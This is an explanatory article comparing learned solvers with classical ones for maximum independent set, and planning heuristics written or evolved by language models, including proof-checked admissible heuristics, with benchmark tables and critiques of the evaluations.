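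The network then turns each node's numbers into a probability that the node belongs to the set. Two neighbours may both get high probabilities, so the program needs another step to produce a valid set. *EDISCO* (2026) uses greedy decoding, which goes through the nodes from highest to lowest probability and adds each one unless the set already contains a neighbour. The program can also draw many candidate sets, 128 in this case, and keep the best.

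Greedy decoding with the last column of the table as the score takes G, skips D and F, and then takes B and C, which gives the largest set. So two rounds of messages are enough to beat the greedy rule on this graph. There is no reason to expect the same score to work on other graphs, so training has to find one that does.

### Greedy against a network on a million nodes

In 2022 Martin Schuetz and two colleagues at Amazon reported that their graph neural network matched or outperformed existing solvers. For independent sets, they had compared it only with a slow approximation algorithm from 1992. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022), in *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, compared the network's published results with those of the greedy minimum-degree rule. They used random graphs of up to a million nodes, where every node had degree 3 or every node had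 degree 5. At degree 5 the greedy rule found sets 6% larger. On a million nodes it ran more than 10,000 times as fast, on a laptop.

If all nodes in a graph have the same degree and start with the same numbers, a message-passing network still gives them identical numbers after any number of rounds, so the designer has to break the tie in some other way. The greedy rule breaks it with its first pick, because deleting nodes leaves others with fewer neighbours and the rule recalculates the degrees after each pick.

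In *Reply to*, Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2023) improved their results by using a different type of graph network and a larger penalty for choosing neighbours. Their sets reached 94.7% of a known upper limit at degree 3, matching the greedy rule, but a small gap remained at degree 5. They also argued that sparse random graphs favour greedy rules, that real networks have hubs and other structure, and that their method handles many other problems.

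The objection about generality is fair, but matching the greedy rule is a low standard. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi note that simulated annealing, a common method that makes random changes and gradually stops accepting harmful ones, reaches 98.4% at degree 3. They consider these graphs easy and propose testing on degrees above 16. The Amazon network also trains from scratch on every graph, so the dispute provides little evidence about whether what a network learns from one graph can help on the next.

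### Replacing the network with random numbers

The guided tree search that Zhuwen Li and colleagues published in 2018 uses a network trained on many graphs as part of a larger search. The search keeps a queue of partial solutions. It removes one, and the network produces 32 different sets of probabilities for the undecided nodes. For each set, the program goes through the nodes from most to least probable, including each one and excluding its neighbours, until it reaches a node that it has already excluded. It then adds the new partial solution to the queue. The full version also uses KaMIS's reductions and local search.

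In *What's Wrong with Deep Learning in Tree Search for Combinatorial Optimization*, Böther, Kißig and colleagues (2022) rewrote this program and replaced the network's output with random numbers. The table gives the average size of the sets found. "Plain" means without reductions or local search.

| Test graphs | Plain, network | Plain, random | Full, network | Full, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
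| Random graphs, 700–800 nodes | 37.13 | 33.69 | 43.91 | 44.02 |
| SATLIB (from logic problems) | 2 of 500 solved | None solved | 426.37 | 426.48 |
| VC-BM (hard by design) | 37.20 | 35.45 | 44.52 | 44.58 |
| DIMACS (from a competition) | 57.68 | 30.06 | 76.57 | 76.51 |

The full program did as well when random numbers replaced the network's output. The good results credited to learning had come from reductions and local search. Without those two techniques, the search almost never finished within 30 seconds on new SATLIB graphs, even though the network had trained on other graphs from SATLIB.

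The network did better than random numbers in the plain search on all four collections, although it did worse on graphs from Reddit. Böther and colleagues therefore go a little too far in concluding that it learned nothing meaningful about the solutions. As with Stockfish's old evaluation, an ablation measures what a component adds to one particular system, and here the reductions and local search already provided what the network had learned.

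To measure what learning contributes to a solver, researchers have to run the same system without the learned part. Comparing the learned solver with a different classical solver can't show this contribution.

The same test gave a different result for Learning What to Defer, a solver trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a reward for larger sets. It found noticeably smaller sets when random numbers replaced its network. After training on SATLIB, it also found nearly optimal sets in most of the other collections, and on DIMACS it took 4 seconds on average, compared with 121 for KaMIS. This supports the best argument for learned solvers, that a company that solves similar problems every day could train a network on them once and then get good answers quickly. Learned methods can also be easier to adapt. When some nodes are worth more than others, KaMIS needs new reduction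 rules, whereas Böther and colleagues could easily extend the plain tree search.

In *Regularized Langevin Dynamics for Combinatorial Optimization*, Feng and Yang (2025) tested two versions of a search that repeatedly flips nodes in or out of the set. One picks out promising flips with a short formula, and the other with a neural network. The formula version found larger sets on all four test collections and took less time. The network made each step so much slower that its version got only a tenth as many attempts, with fewer steps in each. When both versions had equal numbers of attempts and steps, the network version sometimes found larger sets. The condition that failed here was the fifth of the five, on the amount of computation.

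### Learned solvers on familiar graphs

In *Unrealized Expectations*, Wu, Zhao and Arora (2025) made the test as favourable to learning as they could. For each kind of graph, they trained the learned solvers on 4,000 examples and tested them on new graphs of the same kind. Training took up to 96 hours on powerful graphics processors, while KaMIS ran on a single processor thread for at most 24 hours. The greedy rule and the learned solvers each got 20 attempts per graph.

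| Test graphs | Greedy | KaMIS | Learning What to Defer | LTFT | DIFUSCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1,000 nodes, average degree 10 | 303.25 | 316.13 | 311.25 | 297.00 | 303.88 |
| Random, 1,000 nodes, average degree 100 | 60.63 | 66.63 | 63.88 | 60.88 | 55.38 |
| Random, 3,000 nodes, average degree 30 | 451.88 | 493.13 | 473.25 | 449.00 | 413.38 |
| RB (hard by design), 800–1,200 nodes | 39.16 | 42.95 | 32.55 | 38.32 | 36.22 |

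LTFT adds one node at a time, while DIFUSCO outputs a complete set at once. KaMIS did best in every row. Learning What to Defer beat the greedy rule by 3–5% on the random graphs. On the RB graphs, every learned solver did worse than the greedy rule, and Learning What to Defer did much worse.

Local search helped DIFUSCO most, raising its average set size on the 3,000-node graphs from 413 to 443, but the greedy rule with the same local search reached 456. On graphs from real networks, nearly all the methods tied, including greedy. Real graphs do differ from random ones, as Schuetz and colleagues argued, but the real graphs tested were too easy to show any benefit from learning.

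### What holds the networks back

One possible cause is that random graphs contain little for a network to learn. Every pair of nodes has the same chance of being connected, so there are no recurring patterns like the outlines and textures in photographs, and a node's degree may be most of the useful local information. LTFT's choices are consistent with this. On most random graphs with an average degree of 30 or more, it picked a node of the lowest possible degree, as the greedy rule does, over 85% of the time.

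But KaMIS finds larger sets than the greedy rule, so better choices exist. To find where they occur, Wu and colleagues took each finished set and removed its lowest-degree node from the graph, along with that node's neighbours, then repeated this with the nodes that remained in the set. At each step they checked whether any other node left in the graph had a lower degree. The best solvers' sets departed from the greedy rule mainly in the first third of the choices and mostly agreed with it afterwards. Learning What to Defer showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that a network might therefore do best by choosing the first nodes and leaving the rest to the greedy rule.

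The loss is another obstacle. Many solvers train without known answers by minimising

$$L = -\sum_i p_i + \beta\sum_{\text{edges } ij} p_i\,p_j$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of choosing node $i$ and $\beta$ is the penalty for choosing two neighbours. Set $\beta = 2$ and start from the greedy answer in the seven-node graph, with $p = 1$ for A and G and 0 for the rest. The loss is −2, while B, C and G would give −3. But the slope for B is $-1 + 2(p_A + p_D + p_E) = 1$, so raising $p_B$ makes the loss worse. The same holds for C, D, E and F, and lowering A or G also makes it worse. Gradient descent is stuck, much like the bishop unit that always output zero. Feng and Yang reduced the problem by pushing their network to flip a certain number of nodes at every step. Without this, its average set on random graphs of 700–800 nodes fell from 43.34 to 37.73.

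Exact reductions give KaMIS a further advantage because they are correct on every graph and need no training data. Adding reductions alone was enough for the tree search to find sets of the largest possible size, or within a fraction of a percent of it, on four of the five kinds of random graph that Böther and colleagues tested. But reductions can't explain all of KaMIS's lead, which was larger on dense graphs, where there are few low-degree nodes for such rules to work on. KaMIS's local search and its method of combining good sets into better ones probably account for much of the lead there.

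These experiments don't fit a more fundamental explanation from theory, which is a limit on algorithms that use only information within a fixed distance of each node. On random graphs of very high degree, such algorithms can find independent sets at most about half the maximum size. A graph network with a fixed number of rounds is such an algorithm when used alone. For $n$ nodes of average degree $d$, half the maximum is about $n\ln d/d$, or 340 for the 3,000-node graphs in the table. Every method in that row, including greedy, exceeded 340, so the limit evidently doesn't apply to graphs of this size.

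### Results from 2026

A learned solver has beaten KaMIS on one standard test. *Unsupervised Diffusion Solver for Combinatorial Optimization via Combinatorial Adjoint Matching* (Feng, Suresh and Yang, 2026) introduced CAM, whose network revises a selection of nodes over many steps. For each node in the final selection, training calculates how flipping it would change the loss, then uses the result to correct the earlier steps. The table compares CAM with KaMIS and with Feng and Yang's two earlier searches.

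| Test graphs | KaMIS | Formula, no network | Earlier network | CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RB, 200–300 nodes | 20.10 | 19.97 | 19.52 | 19.91 |
| RB, 800–1,200 nodes | 43.15 | 40.19 | 38.46 | 41.25 |
| Random, 700–800 nodes | 44.87 | 44.10 | 43.34 | 44.16 |
| Random, 9,000–11,000 nodes | 381.31 | 375.31 | 363.34 | 384.38 |

On the largest graphs, CAM took under 6 minutes for the whole test set and KaMIS took 7.6 hours, though on different hardware. CAM had trained only on the graphs of 700–800 nodes, so what it learned carried over to much larger ones. The KaMIS figures match those in Feng and Yang's 2025 paper, so they probably don't come from a new run. KaMIS still leads on the other three collections, and on two of them CAM does about as well as the formula that uses no network.

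Chen and Li use networks to shrink the graph. One network chooses which groups of nodes to merge, another chooses which partial sets to keep for each group, and an ordinary search solves the smaller problem. On dense random graphs with 2,000 nodes, their method found sets averaging 23.32 nodes, against 23.14 for KaMIS with its search limited to the same time. On sparse graphs with 500 nodes, KaMIS found larger sets, averaging 91.56 nodes against 90.20. Chen and Li's program did worse when they replaced one or both networks with handwritten scores. So the networks help, but the lead over KaMIS on dense graphs is small and depends on the time limit.

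The largest graphs remain difficult for learned solvers. *FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 learned methods on eight kinds of problem, including independent sets in graphs with up to 8 million nodes. The best classical solvers clearly outperformed them overall. Neural solvers often ran out of memory and did worse when the test problems differed in size or structure from the training data.

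KaMIS also does poorly on some kinds of graphs. *SailSearch* (Verma, Sarpatwar and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method developed with language-model agents, builds graphs from parity equations. Each equation fixes the parity of three bits, which leaves four possible assignments. Each assignment becomes a node. Edges join every pair of assignments to the same equation, and many pairs from different equations that disagree about a shared bit. A largest independent set contains one node per equation and solves the system.

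Thirteen configurations of classical solvers, including KaMIS, never found a largest set in eight-hour runs on nine such graphs. On the biggest graph, with 3,996 nodes, the best set they found had 984 nodes, while the largest has 999. Every node has at least nine neighbours, so a rule like the one that merged A, B and C does not apply anywhere at the start. A program that recognises the equations and solves them by Gaussian elimination found a largest set in each graph in under 0.08 seconds.

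## Planning: learned heuristics, and heuristics written as code by language models

Solving a planning problem means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. As with independent sets, researchers have spent decades writing rules to guide the search. Neural networks now learn such rules from examples, and since 2025 language models have been writing them as ordinary programs.

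A state is a set of facts. Each action has preconditions that must be true beforehand, and it adds some facts and deletes others. Suppose a lift can reach any floor in one move. It is on floor 1, and Ann and Ben are waiting on floor 2 to go to floor 3. Moving to floor 2 requires the fact "the lift is on floor 1", deletes it, and adds "the lift is on floor 2". The shortest plan has six actions: the lift moves to floor 2, both passengers board, the lift moves to floor 3, and both leave.

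A heuristic estimates the remaining cost from a state to the goal, so it is planning's version of an evaluation function. Greedy best-first search continues from the state with the lowest estimate and returns the first plan it finds. A* search adds the cost so far to the estimate. If the heuristic is admissible, meaning it never overestimates, A* returns a lowest-cost plan.

### A heuristic that ignores deletions

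The additive heuristic is a classic handwritten one. It pretends that actions never delete anything and works out a cost for each fact separately. A fact that is already true costs 0. If every action costs 1, any other fact $p$ costs

$$c(p) = \min_{a\ \text{adds}\ p}\Big(1 + \sum_{q\,\in\,\text{pre}(a)} c(q)\Big)$$

where $\text{pre}(a)$ is the set of preconditions of action $a$. The heuristic is the sum of the costs of the goals.

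| Fact | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lift on floor 2 | one move | 1 |
| Lift on floor 3 | one move | 1 |
| Ann aboard | 1 + lift on floor 2 | 2 |
| Ann arrived | 1 + Ann aboard + lift on floor 3 | 4 |

Ben's costs are the same, so the estimate is 8. The true cost is 6, so the heuristic is not admissible. It counts both moves once for each passenger, although the passengers share the lift.

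FF, another classic heuristic, finds a complete plan for the problem without deletions and counts each action once, which gives the correct 6 here. Ignoring deletions can also make an estimate too low. If Ann were alone and wanted to go to floor 1, the shortest plan would have four actions, but both heuristics give 3. Without deletions, the lift still counts as being on floor 1 after it leaves, so the estimate omits the trip back.

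Both heuristics need only a description of the actions, so they work in any domain (a family of problems with the same kinds of objects and actions).

### Better estimates that solve fewer problems

A search's running time is the number of states it evaluates multiplied by the time per state. If a better heuristic cuts the number of states to a tenth but takes 20 times as long on each, the search takes twice as long. Stockfish's developers faced the same trade-off in chess.

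Gestrin and Seipp measured this for 19 handwritten heuristics in *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (2026), using greedy search on 720 tasks with 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory for each. FF, which uses any reasonably short plan without deletions, solved 350 tasks. Finding the shortest such plan is a hard problem, and a heuristic that does so solved only 214.

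At the other extreme, counting the unmet goals solved 334 tasks, not far behind the additive heuristic's 352. Goal counting ran out of memory on 336 tasks and out of time on 2, because it evaluates states so fast that they fill the memory. The additive heuristic ran out of time on 314 tasks and out of memory on 4.

### Graph networks against designed graph features

A graph neural network, which passes messages along edges, can learn a heuristic from planning problems represented as graphs. *Learning Domain-Independent Heuristics for Grounded and Lifted Planning* (Chen, Thiébaux and Trevizan, 2023) gives each fact and each action a node, and uses labelled edges to link each action to its preconditions and to the facts it adds or deletes. The paper proves that such a network can approximate the additive heuristic as closely as desired, provided that the costs stay below a fixed limit and settle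 within a fixed number of steps. In the lift example, the costs settle in three steps, first for the lift's positions, then for being aboard, and then for arriving. Like the universal approximation theorem, this result establishes only the first of the five conditions.

A few months later, *Return to Tradition* (Chen, Trevizan and Thiébaux, 2024), by the same researchers, replaced the network's trained messages with a fixed rule. The graph has a node for each object, true fact and goal, and a node's starting colour records what it is, for instance an unmet goal. In each of four rounds, every node gets a new colour that depends on its own colour and its neighbours' colours. Each feature is the number of nodes of one colour. In Blocksworld, where a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks, one feature counts the blocks that are correctly on the table and have the right block on top. Classical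 regression then gives each feature a weight, using states from optimal plans for small problems.

The test tasks came from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Every method in the table except LAMA used greedy best-first search with a single heuristic.

| Method | Tasks solved, of 900 |
|---|---|
| Graph network (Muninn) | 365 |
| Graph network (GOOSE, two versions) | 398 and 413 |
| FF | 430 |
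| Graph features with support vector regression | 491 |
| Graph features with Gaussian process regression | 502 |
| LAMA, a planner that combines several handwritten heuristics | 557 |

The regression models trained in under four seconds on average and had between 108 and about 23,000 parameters, compared with at least 54,000 for the networks.

Chen and colleagues proved that, on the same graph, a message-passing network can distinguish exactly the same pairs of problems as the colours can, so a smaller hypothesis class doesn't explain the GOOSE networks' lower scores. The fourth condition is a more likely explanation, since the networks had to learn from small tasks and then solve much larger ones. In Blocksworld, the largest task had 29 blocks in training and 488 in the test. A linear rule on counts is more likely to work on larger problems than a flexible function is. When the researchers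 replaced the linear rule with a more flexible one, the number of solved tasks fell to 238, which they attributed to overfitting.

In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, Gaussian process regression solved 38 tasks and FF solved 36. It evaluated more states than FF, but each evaluation was faster. In Transport, the designed features solved only 29 tasks, while FF solved 41. Four rounds reach only four steps through the graph, too few to follow a route across a map.

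Networks have since improved a great deal, largely through better training. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner, 2026) trains a network without needing optimal plans. The network guides a search on the training problems, learns from the results, and then guides the next search better. After training on fewer than 30 blocks, it solved problems with 488 blocks without any search, just by taking the action it rated highest. It remained weak in Floortile, where robots must paint a floor without trapping themselves. *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues, 2026) added a short look-ahead to a similar network and significantly surpassed LAMA on the 2023 competition tasks. The 2024 ranking therefore reflects how people trained networks at that time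 more than what networks can learn.

### Asking a language model for 25 programs

In early 2025, *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* introduced a planner whose heuristics a language model writes in Rust. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) simplified the approach in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*. For each domain, they gave a language model the description of the actions, two example tasks, and handwritten heuristics for two other domains, and asked for a heuristic in Python. They sent the same request 25 times, ran each program on up to 99 training tasks for five minutes per task, and kept the one that solved the most. They broke ties by choosing the program that found plans faster.

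DeepSeek R1 wrote a simple program for Blocksworld. For each misplaced block with $k$ blocks above it, the program adds $2(k+1)$ to its estimate. Suppose c is on b and b is on a, and the goal is to have a on b and b on c. The program adds 6 for a and 4 for b. The total of 10 is well above the six actions in the shortest plan, partly because the program counts the removal of c twice. This does little harm in greedy search, which uses the estimates only to rank states.

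DeepSeek R1's programs solved 373 of 720 tasks, compared with 371 for regression on graph features and 324 for the additive heuristic, the best of six handwritten ones. R1's programs ran in a slow Python planner, while the handwritten heuristics ran in a fast C++ one. But R1's lead over the additive heuristic came from Blocksworld and Spanner, where its programs solved 62 more tasks. They solved 13 fewer in the other six domains combined.

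Some domains hardly need a heuristic. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) also had language models write policies, which are programs that choose the next action directly. The policies solved 563 of the 900 competition tasks, against 397 for heuristics from the same models. They solved every task in six domains, which evidently have a simple strategy, and none in Floortile or Sokoban. Their plans were sometimes very poor, up to 100 times as long as LAMA's in Transport.

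### Evolving a heuristic for every domain

All these programs work in a single domain. Gestrin and Seipp wanted one that would work in any domain, as FF does, and they used evolution to find it. Each round of their loop has four steps:

1. The system picks an earlier program as a parent and asks a language model to rewrite it, also showing the model some of the best programs so far.
2. If the new program doesn't compile or crashes, a language model gets the error message and up to four attempts at a repair.
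3. Greedy search runs with the new program on 100 training tasks from ten domains.
4. The system places the program in a grid according to its speed and how few states it needs, and keeps the best program in each cell. A slow program with good estimates therefore doesn't have to compete with a fast, crude one.

A task counts 0 if the search fails and 1 if it succeeds within a second. If it takes $t$ seconds out of a limit of $T$, the task counts

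$$0.25 + 0.75\left(1 - \frac{\log t}{\log T}\right)$$

With a 30-second limit, a task solved in 5 seconds scores about 0.65. Three quarters of the score depends on speed, so the system gets feedback even when a change doesn't solve any new task.

After 320 rounds per run, the best program solved 368 of the 720 test tasks, against 352 for the additive heuristic. The program is a variant of FF that finds a plan while ignoring deletions, then adds a penalty when several actions change the same thing. In the lift example, FF's plan moves the lift from floor 1 to floor 2 and also from floor 1 to floor 3, a conflict that FF ignores. The program also adds a penalty for each unmet goal, so its estimate in this example is at least 15, although the true cost is 6.

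The run that produced this program started from a heuristic that gives no guidance, and nobody had shown the language models FF. Gestrin and Seipp conclude that the models had memorised it. Another run started from FF and produced a program that computes the same values faster. That program solved 352 tasks, only two more than FF, so the extra penalties probably account for most of the best program's gain over FF. Two programs with less familiar designs solved 333 and 306 tasks.

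### Estimates that cannot be too high

None of these heuristics is admissible, so A* can't use them to guarantee an optimal plan. A planner can get this guarantee by using learning only to choose how to simplify the problem. For example, if it ignores Ben and keeps only the facts about Ann and the lift, the shortest plan has four actions. This can't be an overestimate, because every plan for both passengers also delivers Ann. Ignoring Ann instead also gives 4, but adding the two numbers would count the moves twice. If each smaller problem counts a move as half an action, each total is 3, and the sum is exactly 6.

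Splitting costs this way is called cost partitioning. The resulting estimate is never too high as long as each action's shares add up to no more than its full cost. *Learning Admissible Heuristics via Cost Partitioning* (2026) uses a neural network to set the shares. Poor training makes the estimates less useful but can't make them too high.

*LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (Phung, Drexler and colleagues, June 2026) used a language model to evolve programs that choose which facts to keep, in a similar loop with 100 rounds per domain. On each training task, a program scored 1 point for a valid choice of facts, plus up to 1 for evaluating few states and up to 1 for a short search, both on logarithmic scales. Evaluating 100 states earned the full point, 10,000 half a point, and a million nothing.

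The evolved programs solved 61 of 210 tasks, while a handwritten method that systematically tries sets of up to three facts solved 75. The whole gap came from Miconic, the domain of lifts and passengers, where the evolved programs solved 4 tasks and the handwritten method solved 20. In the other six domains combined, the evolved programs solved 57 and the handwritten method 55. The evolved programs' estimates were usually less accurate but faster to compute. Replacing the facts that weren't goals with random ones reduced the number of solved tasks to 41, so the evolved programs' choice of facts mattered.

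### A heuristic with a proof

Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, published in October, let a language model write any heuristic it likes, provided that it also proves the heuristic admissible. Both are in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. For Miconic, GPT-5.6 Sol arrived at

$$h = 2W + R + F$$

where $W$ is the number of passengers still waiting, $R$ the number riding, and $F$ the number of other floors where somebody has to get on or off. In the example, this is $2\times2 + 0 + 2 = 6$.

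The estimate is zero once everyone has arrived, and no action lowers it by more than 1. Boarding turns a waiting passenger into a riding one, so it lowers $2W + R$ by exactly 1. Leaving lowers $R$ by 1, and a move reaches at most one of the floors in $F$. Any plan therefore needs at least $h$ actions, whatever the number of floors and passengers.

The language model works as an agent that writes a heuristic and proof, runs them on the training tasks, and revises them until it can't improve them further. It tried about ten versions per domain, at an average cost of $17. A separate program then rechecks everything and rejects proofs that skip steps or add assumptions to Lean's logic. It accepts the heuristic only if A* solves at least as many training tasks as Scorpion, a leading handwritten planner, and examines fewer states in total on the tasks that both solve.

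| Test tasks | LeanPlan without a heuristic | Scorpion | LeanPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten competition domains, 900 tasks | 154 | 221 | 281 |
| Three new domains, 270 tasks | 8 | 51 | 67 |

Much of LeanPlan's lead over Scorpion in the competition domains comes from Spanner, in which a worker walks along a one-way path, collecting spanners that can each tighten only one nut. LeanPlan's heuristic immediately detects when too few spanners remain ahead, and LeanPlan solved 72 Spanner tasks while Scorpion solved 30. In the other competition domains, LeanPlan solved 209 tasks and Scorpion 191, although Scorpion did better in four of them. Of the 595 tasks with more objects than any training task, LeanPlan solved 53 and Scorpion 13.

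A proof may rely on assumptions about the domain, for example that each passenger has one destination. LeanPlan checks these assumptions before searching and rejects any task that violates them. It rejected three of the 1,170 test tasks, one of which Scorpion solved. The checks also found an error in the competition's training set, a Floortile task in which a robot stood on a tile marked as empty.

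### Programs that no person wrote

These heuristics are neither clearly learned nor clearly hand-crafted. A neural network, not a person, wrote the Miconic formula using what it had learned from human text, without any training to fit its weights to lift problems. The formula was then selected based on tests on example tasks.

The heuristic can now be any program, so it can use exact loops and counts, which networks struggle to learn. A program can compare the number of spanners with the number of nuts in one line. The selection scores also measure running time or the number of tasks solved within a time limit, so they penalise a slow heuristic directly. A person can also read the resulting program, though Gestrin and Seipp admit that the principle behind one of their evolved programs is difficult to make out.

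Proof is the larger change, because tests can't cover every state of every future task. But a proof establishes only the property being proved. A heuristic that always returns zero is admissible but useless for guiding search, so tests are still needed to show that a heuristic is useful.

Corrêa's and LeanPlan's programs are each specific to one domain, while the handwritten heuristics they were compared with work in any domain. Neither study asked an expert to write a heuristic for the same domain, so the results show that specialised programs beat general ones, but not that language models write better heuristics than people. LeanPlan's tests gave each planner five minutes per task, which is less than Scorpion's recommended settings allow for preparing its estimates. The researchers shortened this preparation and tuned it on the test tasks, which should have helped Scorpion, but a longer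 limit might favour it more.

Gestrin and Seipp's comparison is fairer, since both sides work in any domain, but the lead is only 16 tasks, or about 5%. They argue that this number understates the improvement because the last few tasks are much harder than the typical one. However, they highlighted this program because it did best on the test tasks, though the strongest of the 19 handwritten heuristics was also chosen with hindsight. They used greedy search throughout to isolate the effect of the heuristic, and did not test LAMA, which solved 127 more tasks than FF in the 2024 comparison, so their result shows a lead only over the best single handwritten heuristic and does not extend to the best handwritten planner.

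The language models may also have seen solutions to these well-known domains in their training data. Chen, Zenn and colleagues tested this by replacing every name with a meaningless symbol, so that "at dog kitchen" became "p2 o1 o3". The heuristics got clearly better in three domains and clearly worse in two, so they didn't depend on familiar words. A model could still recognise a domain from the structure of its actions, though. LeanPlan's three new domains are better evidence, because nobody had published them before the experiments, so the language model can't have recalled heuristics for them. Its heuristics still solved 67 tasks, compared with Scorpion's 51. Like a human expert, it may well have reused general techniques from the planning literature, such as counting unavoidable actions.
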